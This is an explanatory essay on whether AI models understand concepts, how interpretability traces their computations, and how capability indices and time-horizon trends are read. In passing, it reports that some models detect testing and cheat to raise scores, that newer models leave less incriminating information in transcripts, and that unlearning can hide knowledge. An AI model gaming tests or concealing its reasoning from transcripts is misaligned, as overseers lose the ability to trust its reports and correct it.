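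*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the small transformer's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. The transformer began training with no information about which bins were neighbours, and it never learned an accurate map of them. Without accurate distances, it couldn't have worked out the force.

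Liu and colleagues gave their transformer ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. With these changes, it learned Kepler's ellipses. It learned Newton's forces only after they also limited it to the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, the next position depends only on the last two positions and the acceleration a, which comes from the force:

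next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

A transformer given a long stretch of an orbit can continue it by fitting an ellipse, without computing the force. Vafa and colleagues' result therefore holds for their set-up but isn't a general limit of transformers. Liu and colleagues succeeded partly because they knew which law they were looking for and removed the easier way to predict the orbit. Researchers training a model on an unsolved problem wouldn't know the law in advance.

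### Puzzles that grow longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and cannot place a larger disk on a smaller one.

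The solution for n disks uses the solution for n − 1. The player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but models began to fail at around eight disks. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain size. As puzzles approached that size, models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or a checker-jumping puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed reasoning that carries over to harder versions of a problem.

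*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the experiments did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out a long answer, because models had to list every move and can produce only a limited amount of text. It also objects that some of the puzzles were impossible. The river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three.

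Neither objection explains every failure. If each move takes about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), the solution for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit, but the solution for eight would need only about 2,500. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river crossing with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and made its first mistake after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few examples of this puzzle in training, which would suggest that it relied more on familiarity than on the rules.

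The *Comment* also argues that a solution's length is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. A small chance of error at each move is enough to produce a collapse in accuracy like the one in the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes at 99% accuracy per move | Chance of no mistakes at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
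| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

A person who perfectly understood the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves if they had to list them without seeing the pegs. Such mistakes would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, since the puzzle is so famous that they probably knew the method already.

At least part of the finding held in 2026, when *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* tested two frontier models on a different kind of problem, built from circuits. Their accuracy still collapsed when a problem needed many steps, but they did much better on long problems when they could write and run code. This weakens Shojaee and colleagues' conclusion. A short program for the Tower of Hanoi works for any number of disks, so a model that can write one has stated the general rule, and the computer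 only carries it out.

### Unfamiliar games and new proofs

All three 2025 studies used models that are now well behind the frontier. Since then, models have succeeded at tasks that seem to require the abilities these studies found lacking.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in game-like environments it hasn't seen, where it has to work out the rules by acting. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used its own scaffold for GPT-6 Astra and changed two settings, though it didn't tailor the changes to this test. These changes may account for some of the gap between the models.

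The number of actions matters as much as the score, because a model could finish a level by trying everything. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It therefore learned the rules of new environments from little experience, which the small transformer couldn't do with forces. Practice on similar games may have helped, but human players benefit from that too.

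New mathematics is even stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The bound had been 246 for more than a decade before the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. The model also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed.

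A model can't produce a new proof by recall, because the proof didn't exist before. It may combine techniques it has read about, as mathematicians do, but it still has to find a combination that nobody had found. It also has to use every concept correctly, since one wrong step can ruin the argument. If a proof has 200 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, only 13% of its attempts will be sound. A model that produces long, correct proofs must either be more accurate than that or find and repair its own mistakes.

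These proofs show that models can use mathematical concepts productively in cases their training didn't cover. They are weaker evidence that models use concepts consistently. A published proof may be the best of many attempts, with the failures discarded by a proof checker or a mathematician, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues counted every failure. A model that proves a theorem about primes could also misjudge whether two words rhyme. Nor can a correct proof show whether the model's internal representation of the subject is right, because the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the model found it.

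### Reliable use or the right internal model

One view is that understanding a concept simply means using it reliably across cases. Teachers judge pupils this way, and Block gives his Martians credit without requiring their minds to work like ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that even Block's machine shows its lack of intelligence in how it uses language, not in its inner processes.

On this view, a model can fail a test of a concept it understands, since performance can fall short of competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because the question is confusingly worded. Models usually don't get the instructions and practice rounds that people often get before a test. If a model passes every fair test that anyone can devise, including tests of how it adapts to new tasks, it's hard to say what its understanding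 still lacks.

The opposing view is that reliable use is only a sign of understanding. A test can cover only some cases, and what we can expect in the others depends on how the model produced its answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the highest form of understanding as a grasp of the principle that unifies many facts, so that a system no longer has to rely on memorised cases.

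For example, one system might predict a planet's orbit by extending an ellipse, and another by calculating forces. Their predictions could be equally good for years. If another star passed close by, only the system that calculated forces could predict the planet's new path. That system understood more all along, though no earlier test had shown it. Fluent explanations might not reveal the difference either. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) raises the possibility that a system could explain something convincingly without the competence such explanations normally indicate.

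A defender of the first view can reply that the passing star is another case, which the first system fails. If "across cases" includes every possible case, the two views disagree only about systems like Block's machine, which would behave perfectly by looking everything up. Shieber's calculation shows that nobody could build one for a conversation of any real length. For systems that people can build, the dispute is mostly about what evidence to collect.

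More varied tests are usually a better place to start than looking inside an AI system. They can reveal a wrong internal model on their own, as Vafa and colleagues' experiment did. To look for the right internal model, researchers must first know what it would be, which they do for gravity and Othello but probably not for literary taste. Looking inside matters most when the important cases are too rare or dangerous to test in advance, although what researchers can see there is still limited.

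The two views also describe Claude Opus 5's beam problems differently. On the first, Opus 5 only partly grasped structural collapse, because it applied the concept in one kind of question but not in another. On the second, it may have had the right model of collapse but failed to use it when filling in a longer answer. On either view, an engineer who relied on Opus 5 would need to ask separately whether the beam can carry the load.

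## Whether anyone knows how the models get their answers

Developers choose a model's training data and training procedure, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* explains that even the engineers who train language models don't really know how they produce a poem or a recipe. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps of the computation from these numbers. Some of the field's clearest evidence comes from networks small enough to analyze in detail, where different methods can produce the same perfect score.

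### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The networks did the same with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many learned to represent the numbers as points spaced evenly around a circle, but they used the circle in different ways.

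On a 12-hour dial, the hours are 30° apart. The "Clock" algorithm adds 10 and 3 by adding their angles, 300° and 90°. The sum is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

The "Pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between the two inputs, inside the circle, instead of adding their angles. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, from 15° to 195°. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is on.

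| Sum | Angles of the inputs | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the centre (edge = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 0° and 30° | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 150° and 240° | 390°, or 30° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 390°, or 30° | 15° | 0.26 |

The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers that sit opposite each other on the dial, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 4 and 10 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, although 4 + 10 gives 2 and 1 + 7 gives 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

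The formulas show how much this matters. For inputs a and b, the network gives every candidate answer c a score and picks the highest:

Clock score = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Pizza score = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Here k is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. But the Pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks towards zero when the inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. A little noise can then make the network give a wrong answer.

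The networks compensated by using several circles at once. One Pizza network had circles with k equal to 3, 17 and 44. For inputs that differ by 10, the extra factor is only 0.03 for k = 3 and 0.13 for k = 44, but it is 0.93 for k = 17, so that circle can determine the answer. This network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

A Pizza network and a Clock network both got all 3,481 pairs right, so their answers couldn't show which was which. Zhong and colleagues measured how a small shift in each input's position would change the scores. A Pizza network averages the two inputs, which treats them alike, so both shifts should have the same effect. The effects were 99% similar in one network and 33% similar in another. The Pizza formula also accounted for over 99% of the variation in the first network's scores on a single circle,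 compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on its design. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the part that moves information between positions in the text. When the researchers weakened attention, networks tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, which needs only absolute values. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6% to 12% among deeper networks.

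Later researchers have disputed how different the two algorithms are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found that a Clock network's intermediate values form the same filled disc as a Pizza network's. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same, more general procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and together the groups leave only one candidate. The networks still differ in measured ways, but whether they use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how detailed the description is. Specialists still disagree about networks that only add, so a full account of a frontier model is likely to be much harder to agree on.

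### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows each network's output for every possible input, so no test of behaviour could tell the two apart.

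One network came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other came from conventional training, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step until its output matches a target. Because these networks are so small, the researchers could also draw a picture of what each neuron computes.

In the Picbreeder network, the parts were mostly separate and reusable. For example, a single neuron that responds equally to left and right can make everything built on it symmetrical. The conventionally trained network had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured, entangled representation. It split one regularity into disconnected pieces and tied unrelated features together, which they compare to a program full of copied and pasted code. When they varied single connections, the Picbreeder network was far better at changing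 one underlying feature of the image while keeping the rest coherent.

The difference appears when someone changes the network or trains it further. If a model had separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and arithmetic in physics, a better method learned in one subject wouldn't help it in the other. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have this problem, and that it shows most in areas with little training data. But their evidence comes from networks that each draw one image, and the recent proofs in mathematics suggest that frontier models can do a good deal in such areas, however they work internally.

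### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. One of the prompts asked for the sum of 36 and 59.

Pupils usually add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the one and then add the tens. The tracing showed two paths working in parallel instead. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate places the sum from 88 to 97, the two results together give the answer, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

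When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. It probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to do addition through whatever adjustments reduced its errors in training. Training didn't force the explanation to match the calculation, so a mismatch needn't be deception.

To trace a computation, the researchers first trained a substitute for part of the model, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The substitute has 30 million "features", each active on few inputs and often corresponding to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they added corrections for whatever the features failed to reproduce, and copied the original model's attention patterns. They then calculated which features had strengthened which others on the way to the output, removed the weak links and grouped related features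 by hand. The result is an "attribution graph", a diagram of the steps behind one answer. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method and first applies it to a simpler, 18-layer model.

A graph of the substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by interfering with the original. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph suggested that the model first got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, as the graph predicted. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

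This is strong evidence that the step through Texas affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the graph is complete. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases were selected from the successes, so they can't show how often the model adds or reasons in these ways. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

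### What researchers can read from single neurons

Researchers use substitutes like this one because of a widespread view that networks have more concepts than neurons and pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view is mostly wrong. Cammarata revisits an image model's famous neuron, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It had long served as an example of arbitrary packing, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes.

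Cammarata makes a similar case for language models. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Each step was a small extension of the one before, but someone who looked only at the end result would see unrelated triggers. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases and estimates that about 90% have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

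In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Thezvi's *I Can See Everything* points out that this figure and the 90% figure aren't directly comparable. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Because the model is the same, the gain comes from better tools and a different idea of what counts as one meaning.

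The main dispute is over how much comes from the second of these. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Almost any set of triggers has something in common if the label is broad enough. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on the chosen threshold, and doesn't think the exact number matters much.

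Predictions are a better test than labels, because a label that is too vague will predict badly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

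These results are impressive, but 95% accuracy is less informative when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag almost 5,000. The descriptions also work best for strong activity, though this may not be a serious limitation, since switching off the weakest 92% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

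Supporting evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Individual facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons had an understandable connection to the fact.

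Neurons may also make tracing simpler. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a computation with about as few neurons as learned features of one common kind. Researchers could then trace the model itself, without worrying about what a substitute for it had missed.

All of this work uses open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. But testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs.

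### From one answer to a day's work

Researchers could know what every neuron does on its own and still not know what neurons do together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires along with one for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons and about 47 billion pairs of them, not counting larger groups. Most pairs surely have no special meaning, and Cammarata expects the work to get easier because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. But even with a catalogue of neurons, researchers couldn't be sure that they had missed nothing important.

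An agent's work is even harder to explain. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and an attribution graph explains a single token. An agent that works for a day may produce hundreds of thousands. Most need no explanation. But even if the outcome depended on only five decisions, and tracing gave insight into each at the 2025 study's rate of one in four, researchers could explain all five in about one in 1,000 tasks. Each decision also depends on files the agent has opened, results from its tools and notes it wrote hours earlier.

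People who want to know why an agent did something therefore mostly read its transcript. Transcripts are more reliable than the model's false account of how it added 36 and 59 might suggest. The model gave that account after it had answered, so the account played no part in producing the answer. An agent writes its notes and reasoning before it takes later steps, so they can influence what it does. But they may omit other influences, and newer models put less incriminating information in them. A transcript might show that an agent chose to rewrite a database query, and perhaps the reason it gave, without showing what made that reason persuasive.

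### What a known mechanism would add to a score

Knowing a model's mechanism can help testers decide where to look for failures. A model could get 85 for 36 + 59 by forgetting a carry or by making an estimate that is ten too low, and testers couldn't tell which from the answer alone. But 32 + 51 has no carry, so a tester who believed the model used the school method would expect it to get that sum right, while one who knew about the estimate would realise it could still answer 73. Similarly, a tester who knows that a network uses the Pizza algorithm would try pairs that are nearly opposite on its circles, which might make up only a small part of a random test.

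Examining a model's internal steps can also help separate recall from computation. A model that had memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin would give the same answer as one that worked it out, but swapping Texas for California inside the memorising model shouldn't make it answer Sacramento. If researchers could run a similar test on coding tasks, they could tell whether a model that passed a SWE-bench task had worked out the repair or remembered it. The answer may be a mix of both, since Lindsey and colleagues found a direct shortcut operating alongside the two-step route in the Dallas example.

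A low score can also mislead. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and developers judge them partly by whether the model then scores lower on questions about it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on the score might release such a model believing that nobody could recover the knowledge.

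### Relying on performance before the explanation

People have often used things successfully before knowing how they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the example of steam engines, which ran for a long time before thermodynamics explained them. On this view, an employer needs to know that a model does the job, and good tests can establish that.

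This is a strong argument against banning unexplained systems from ordinary work. Even knowing a mechanism doesn't rule out surprises. Doctors knew how aspirin relieves pain before they linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections.

Aspirin had an excellent record overall, but the danger of Reye's syndrome was concentrated in a group that made up a small part of that record. Similarly, a company that tests a model on routine contracts has learned little about how it handles unusual ones. Even when the test cases resemble the ones the model will face, a clean record only limits how common failures can be. If a model makes no serious mistake in 300 representative trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual 95% standard. That rate is acceptable for drafting charts, but a system that makes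 10,000 payments a month could make 100 bad ones.

The comparison with aspirin fits AI models badly in two ways. An aspirin tablet bought today contains the same compound as one from 1971, whereas developers replace models every few months and companies change scaffolds and prompts in between. Old test results may not apply to the new combination. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which a drug cannot do, and some raise their scores by cheating, so their test results may not represent their behaviour at work.

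The reasoning is therefore safest when the work resembles the tests, the system stays the same, and someone can notice and undo a mistake before it does much harm. Epoch's use of Claude Fable 5.1 for basic charts meets these conditions well, because a person can look at each chart before publishing it. Letting an agent change a bank's security settings overnight does not meet them. A failure there might be rare, hard to see and expensive, and more passes on ordinary tasks would do little to rule it out. Knowing how the model gets its answers would help most in cases like this. Until that is known, people have to rely on limits on what the agent can do and independent checks of its work.

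### Papers whose authors must explain them

How a model arrived at its output matters less if a person can check that output. But checking requires someone who can follow the work, which is no longer a safe assumption in theoretical computer science. *Explaining the New Policies* sets out new rules for the 2027 edition of STOC, one of the field's main conferences. In it, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems, their area or the reasons for studying them.

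Authors may use AI, but they must be human, put their names to the work and take responsibility for it. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public. Each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the result, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

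Under that last rule, understanding is part of what a paper contributes. Conferences exist partly so that people can ask why a method works and what to try next. If the authors can't answer, every reader has to work these things out alone, even when the proof is correct and other researchers can build on it. The number of such papers is growing. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. Its public list has 1,665 papers.

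A video is only moderate evidence of understanding. An author could rehearse a script that a model wrote, and viewers can't ask questions during a recording. Language models can define a concept well and then misapply it, and people can also recite an explanation without understanding it. A speaker who is nervous or working in a second language may understand the proof fully but present it badly. A short live interview would be harder to fake, but holding one for every submission would take reviewers a lot of time. The committee describes all of the rules as experiments.

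A proof assistant such as Lean can do part of the checking. The author writes every definition and step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. The reader doesn't have to trust the model or know how it found the proof. For correctness, a checked proof is better than any benchmark score because it covers every case the theorem describes, not just a limited number of test cases.

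The checker can't confirm that the theorem is the one people wanted. For example, someone could state formally that the village hall's booking program never accepts two overlapping bookings, and Lean could verify a proof of it. But the statement would also be true of a program that refuses every booking. A person has to compare the statement with what the hall needs and notice that it doesn't require the program to accept any bookings.

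A checked proof also doesn't show a reader why the result is true. It may have thousands of small steps, and the one new idea may look no different from routine algebra. Mathematicians read proofs partly to find such ideas and use them elsewhere, or to see which assumptions they could drop.

A recent case involves 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 holds that each variable added to such a puzzle multiplies the work of solving the hardest cases by at least some fixed factor. AI found a method whose work grows more slowly, with a proof that Lean checked step by step. According to twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are leading a review of the result with Ryan Williams of MIT. The reviewers can establish whether the formal statement matches the intended hypothesis, and explain the method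 to the hundreds of researchers whose papers assumed no such method could exist.

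## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the reading of trends

Benchmarks saturate too quickly to track AI progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale so that people can compare models released years apart. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks, and their relative difficulty is worked out from models tested on more than one.

### From many scores to one scale

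The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point.

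The benchmarks WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. The table shows the expected scores of two models.

| Benchmark | Slope | Model with an ECI of 140 | Model with an ECI of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% |

The stronger model leads by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, but both gaps correspond to the same ten points on the index.

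Epoch AI starts with only the scores and estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. Models that have taken several tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model has taken only a hard one, and each scores 50%. A third model scores 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model is 22 points above the old model and 22 below the new one, so the new model is 44 points above the old one.

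Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those numbers are arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. Every other model gets a 90% interval for its position relative to these two. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's score can shift when results for other models arrive, and a highly specialised model may score low despite excelling in its own field.

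Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A 14-point gain would take a model from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML, or from 50% to 95% on ARC-AGI.

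A rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would reach about 168 in November 2026. The new record was five or six months ahead of that pace. But one or two models aren't enough to tell whether the trend has steepened, because releases are irregular and each score has some error.

### Why order is firmer than distance

If one model beats another on nearly every test, any sensible method will rank it higher, but the size of the gap between them depends on the curve that turns scores into capability. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve, the usual choice, but other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores about as well.

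The same scores can show steady, slowing or accelerating progress, depending on the curve used to convert them into capability. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a test in the first year, 90% in the second and 98.8% in the third. With a logistic curve and a slope of 0.1, capability rises by 22 points each year, so progress looks steady. With the cumulative form of the bell curve, matched to be equally steep in the middle, the gains are 20 and 16 points, so progress looks slower in the second interval. A curve that approaches 100% more gradually than the logistic would make the second gain larger than the first, so progress would look faster.

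This problem affects the real index less because it can use harder tests as models approach the maximum score on easier ones. Between scores of 25% and 75%, the logistic and bell curves differ by only about 2%. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

But the formula assumes that benchmark curves differ only in difficulty and slope, and some surely differ in other ways. If 60% of a benchmark's tasks are easy and the other 40% are very hard, scores will climb quickly to 60% and stay there for a long time. A smooth curve fitted to those scores would make progress look too slow during the plateau and too fast once models begin to solve the hard tasks. Test designers also choose tasks that current models fail, so the set of benchmarks changes along with the models it measures.

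Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point increase should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. It also warns that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. The index is therefore good evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-5, and weaker evidence that progress was faster in one year than in another.

### The cost of a small error in slope

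When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent can finish. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. METR's own estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the five-point rule came from comparing the two measures. Still, the rule shows that the straight line on Epoch AI's chart and the exponential growth in hours on METR's can describe the same progress.

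Small differences in slope lead to large differences in the forecast when people convert the index into hours and extend the line. The table shows how many times longer a horizon becomes under three different doubling times.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 11 | 35 |
| 4 months | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 102 | 1,024 |

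METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, and its recent estimate is close to four. ErnestScribbler's reanalyses of METR's data changed the doubling time by at most about 10%, which is the difference between four months and 3.6. That difference hardly matters for a forecast of next year's models, but it doubles the forecast for three years ahead.

An error in the starting point shifts a forecast by the same amount however far ahead it looks. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long or too short, as ErnestScribbler found possible, and horizons double every four months, the date at which models reach any given horizon shifts by about five months. An error in the slope therefore matters more for predicting when agents will manage month-long tasks, while an error in the starting point matters more to an employer choosing an agent today.

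Trend lines can change for reasons other than better models. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shortened its estimated doubling time by about a fifth. A new scaffold or a larger budget for each task can raise scores. Developers can also train models on the kind of work a test contains, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this may lead it to overestimate some models.

A single improvement of this kind can distort a forecast twice. Suppose horizons really double every four months, or six times in two years. Halfway through, the testers adopt a scaffold that doubles every later result. The chart will show seven doublings, or one every 3.4 months. Anyone who extends that line for another two years will predict a further 128-fold increase instead of a 64-fold one, as if the testers would find another such scaffold.

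The trend also depends on which models are plotted. The best ECI score began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the results by company and found that only OpenAI's scores had begun rising faster at that point. OpenAI then led for a while, so its trend was almost the same as the industry's. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025.

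### Naam's comparison with real work

On 20 November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that forecasts based on these charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. Naam compared such projections with the 80% horizons on real work, which were 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

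From the ECI, Naam inferred horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times longer than their real-world horizons. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high. Naam also found that from June to October, OpenAI's real-world horizon had grown much more slowly than the forecasts, so the gap was widening.

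The claim that the gap is growing has the most serious consequences. If real work lagged behind the charts by a constant factor of 33, agents would need only five doublings, or about 20 months, to reach today's inferred horizon on real work. But if the gap keeps growing, extending METR's line won't give the right date for real work.

Part of the gap comes from who is timed. METR times newcomers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates refer to people who know the company's code, a 16-minute task there could take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. Naam is right that this can't explain the whole gap. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave gaps of 3.3 and 4.1, and ten is the upper end of the estimate.

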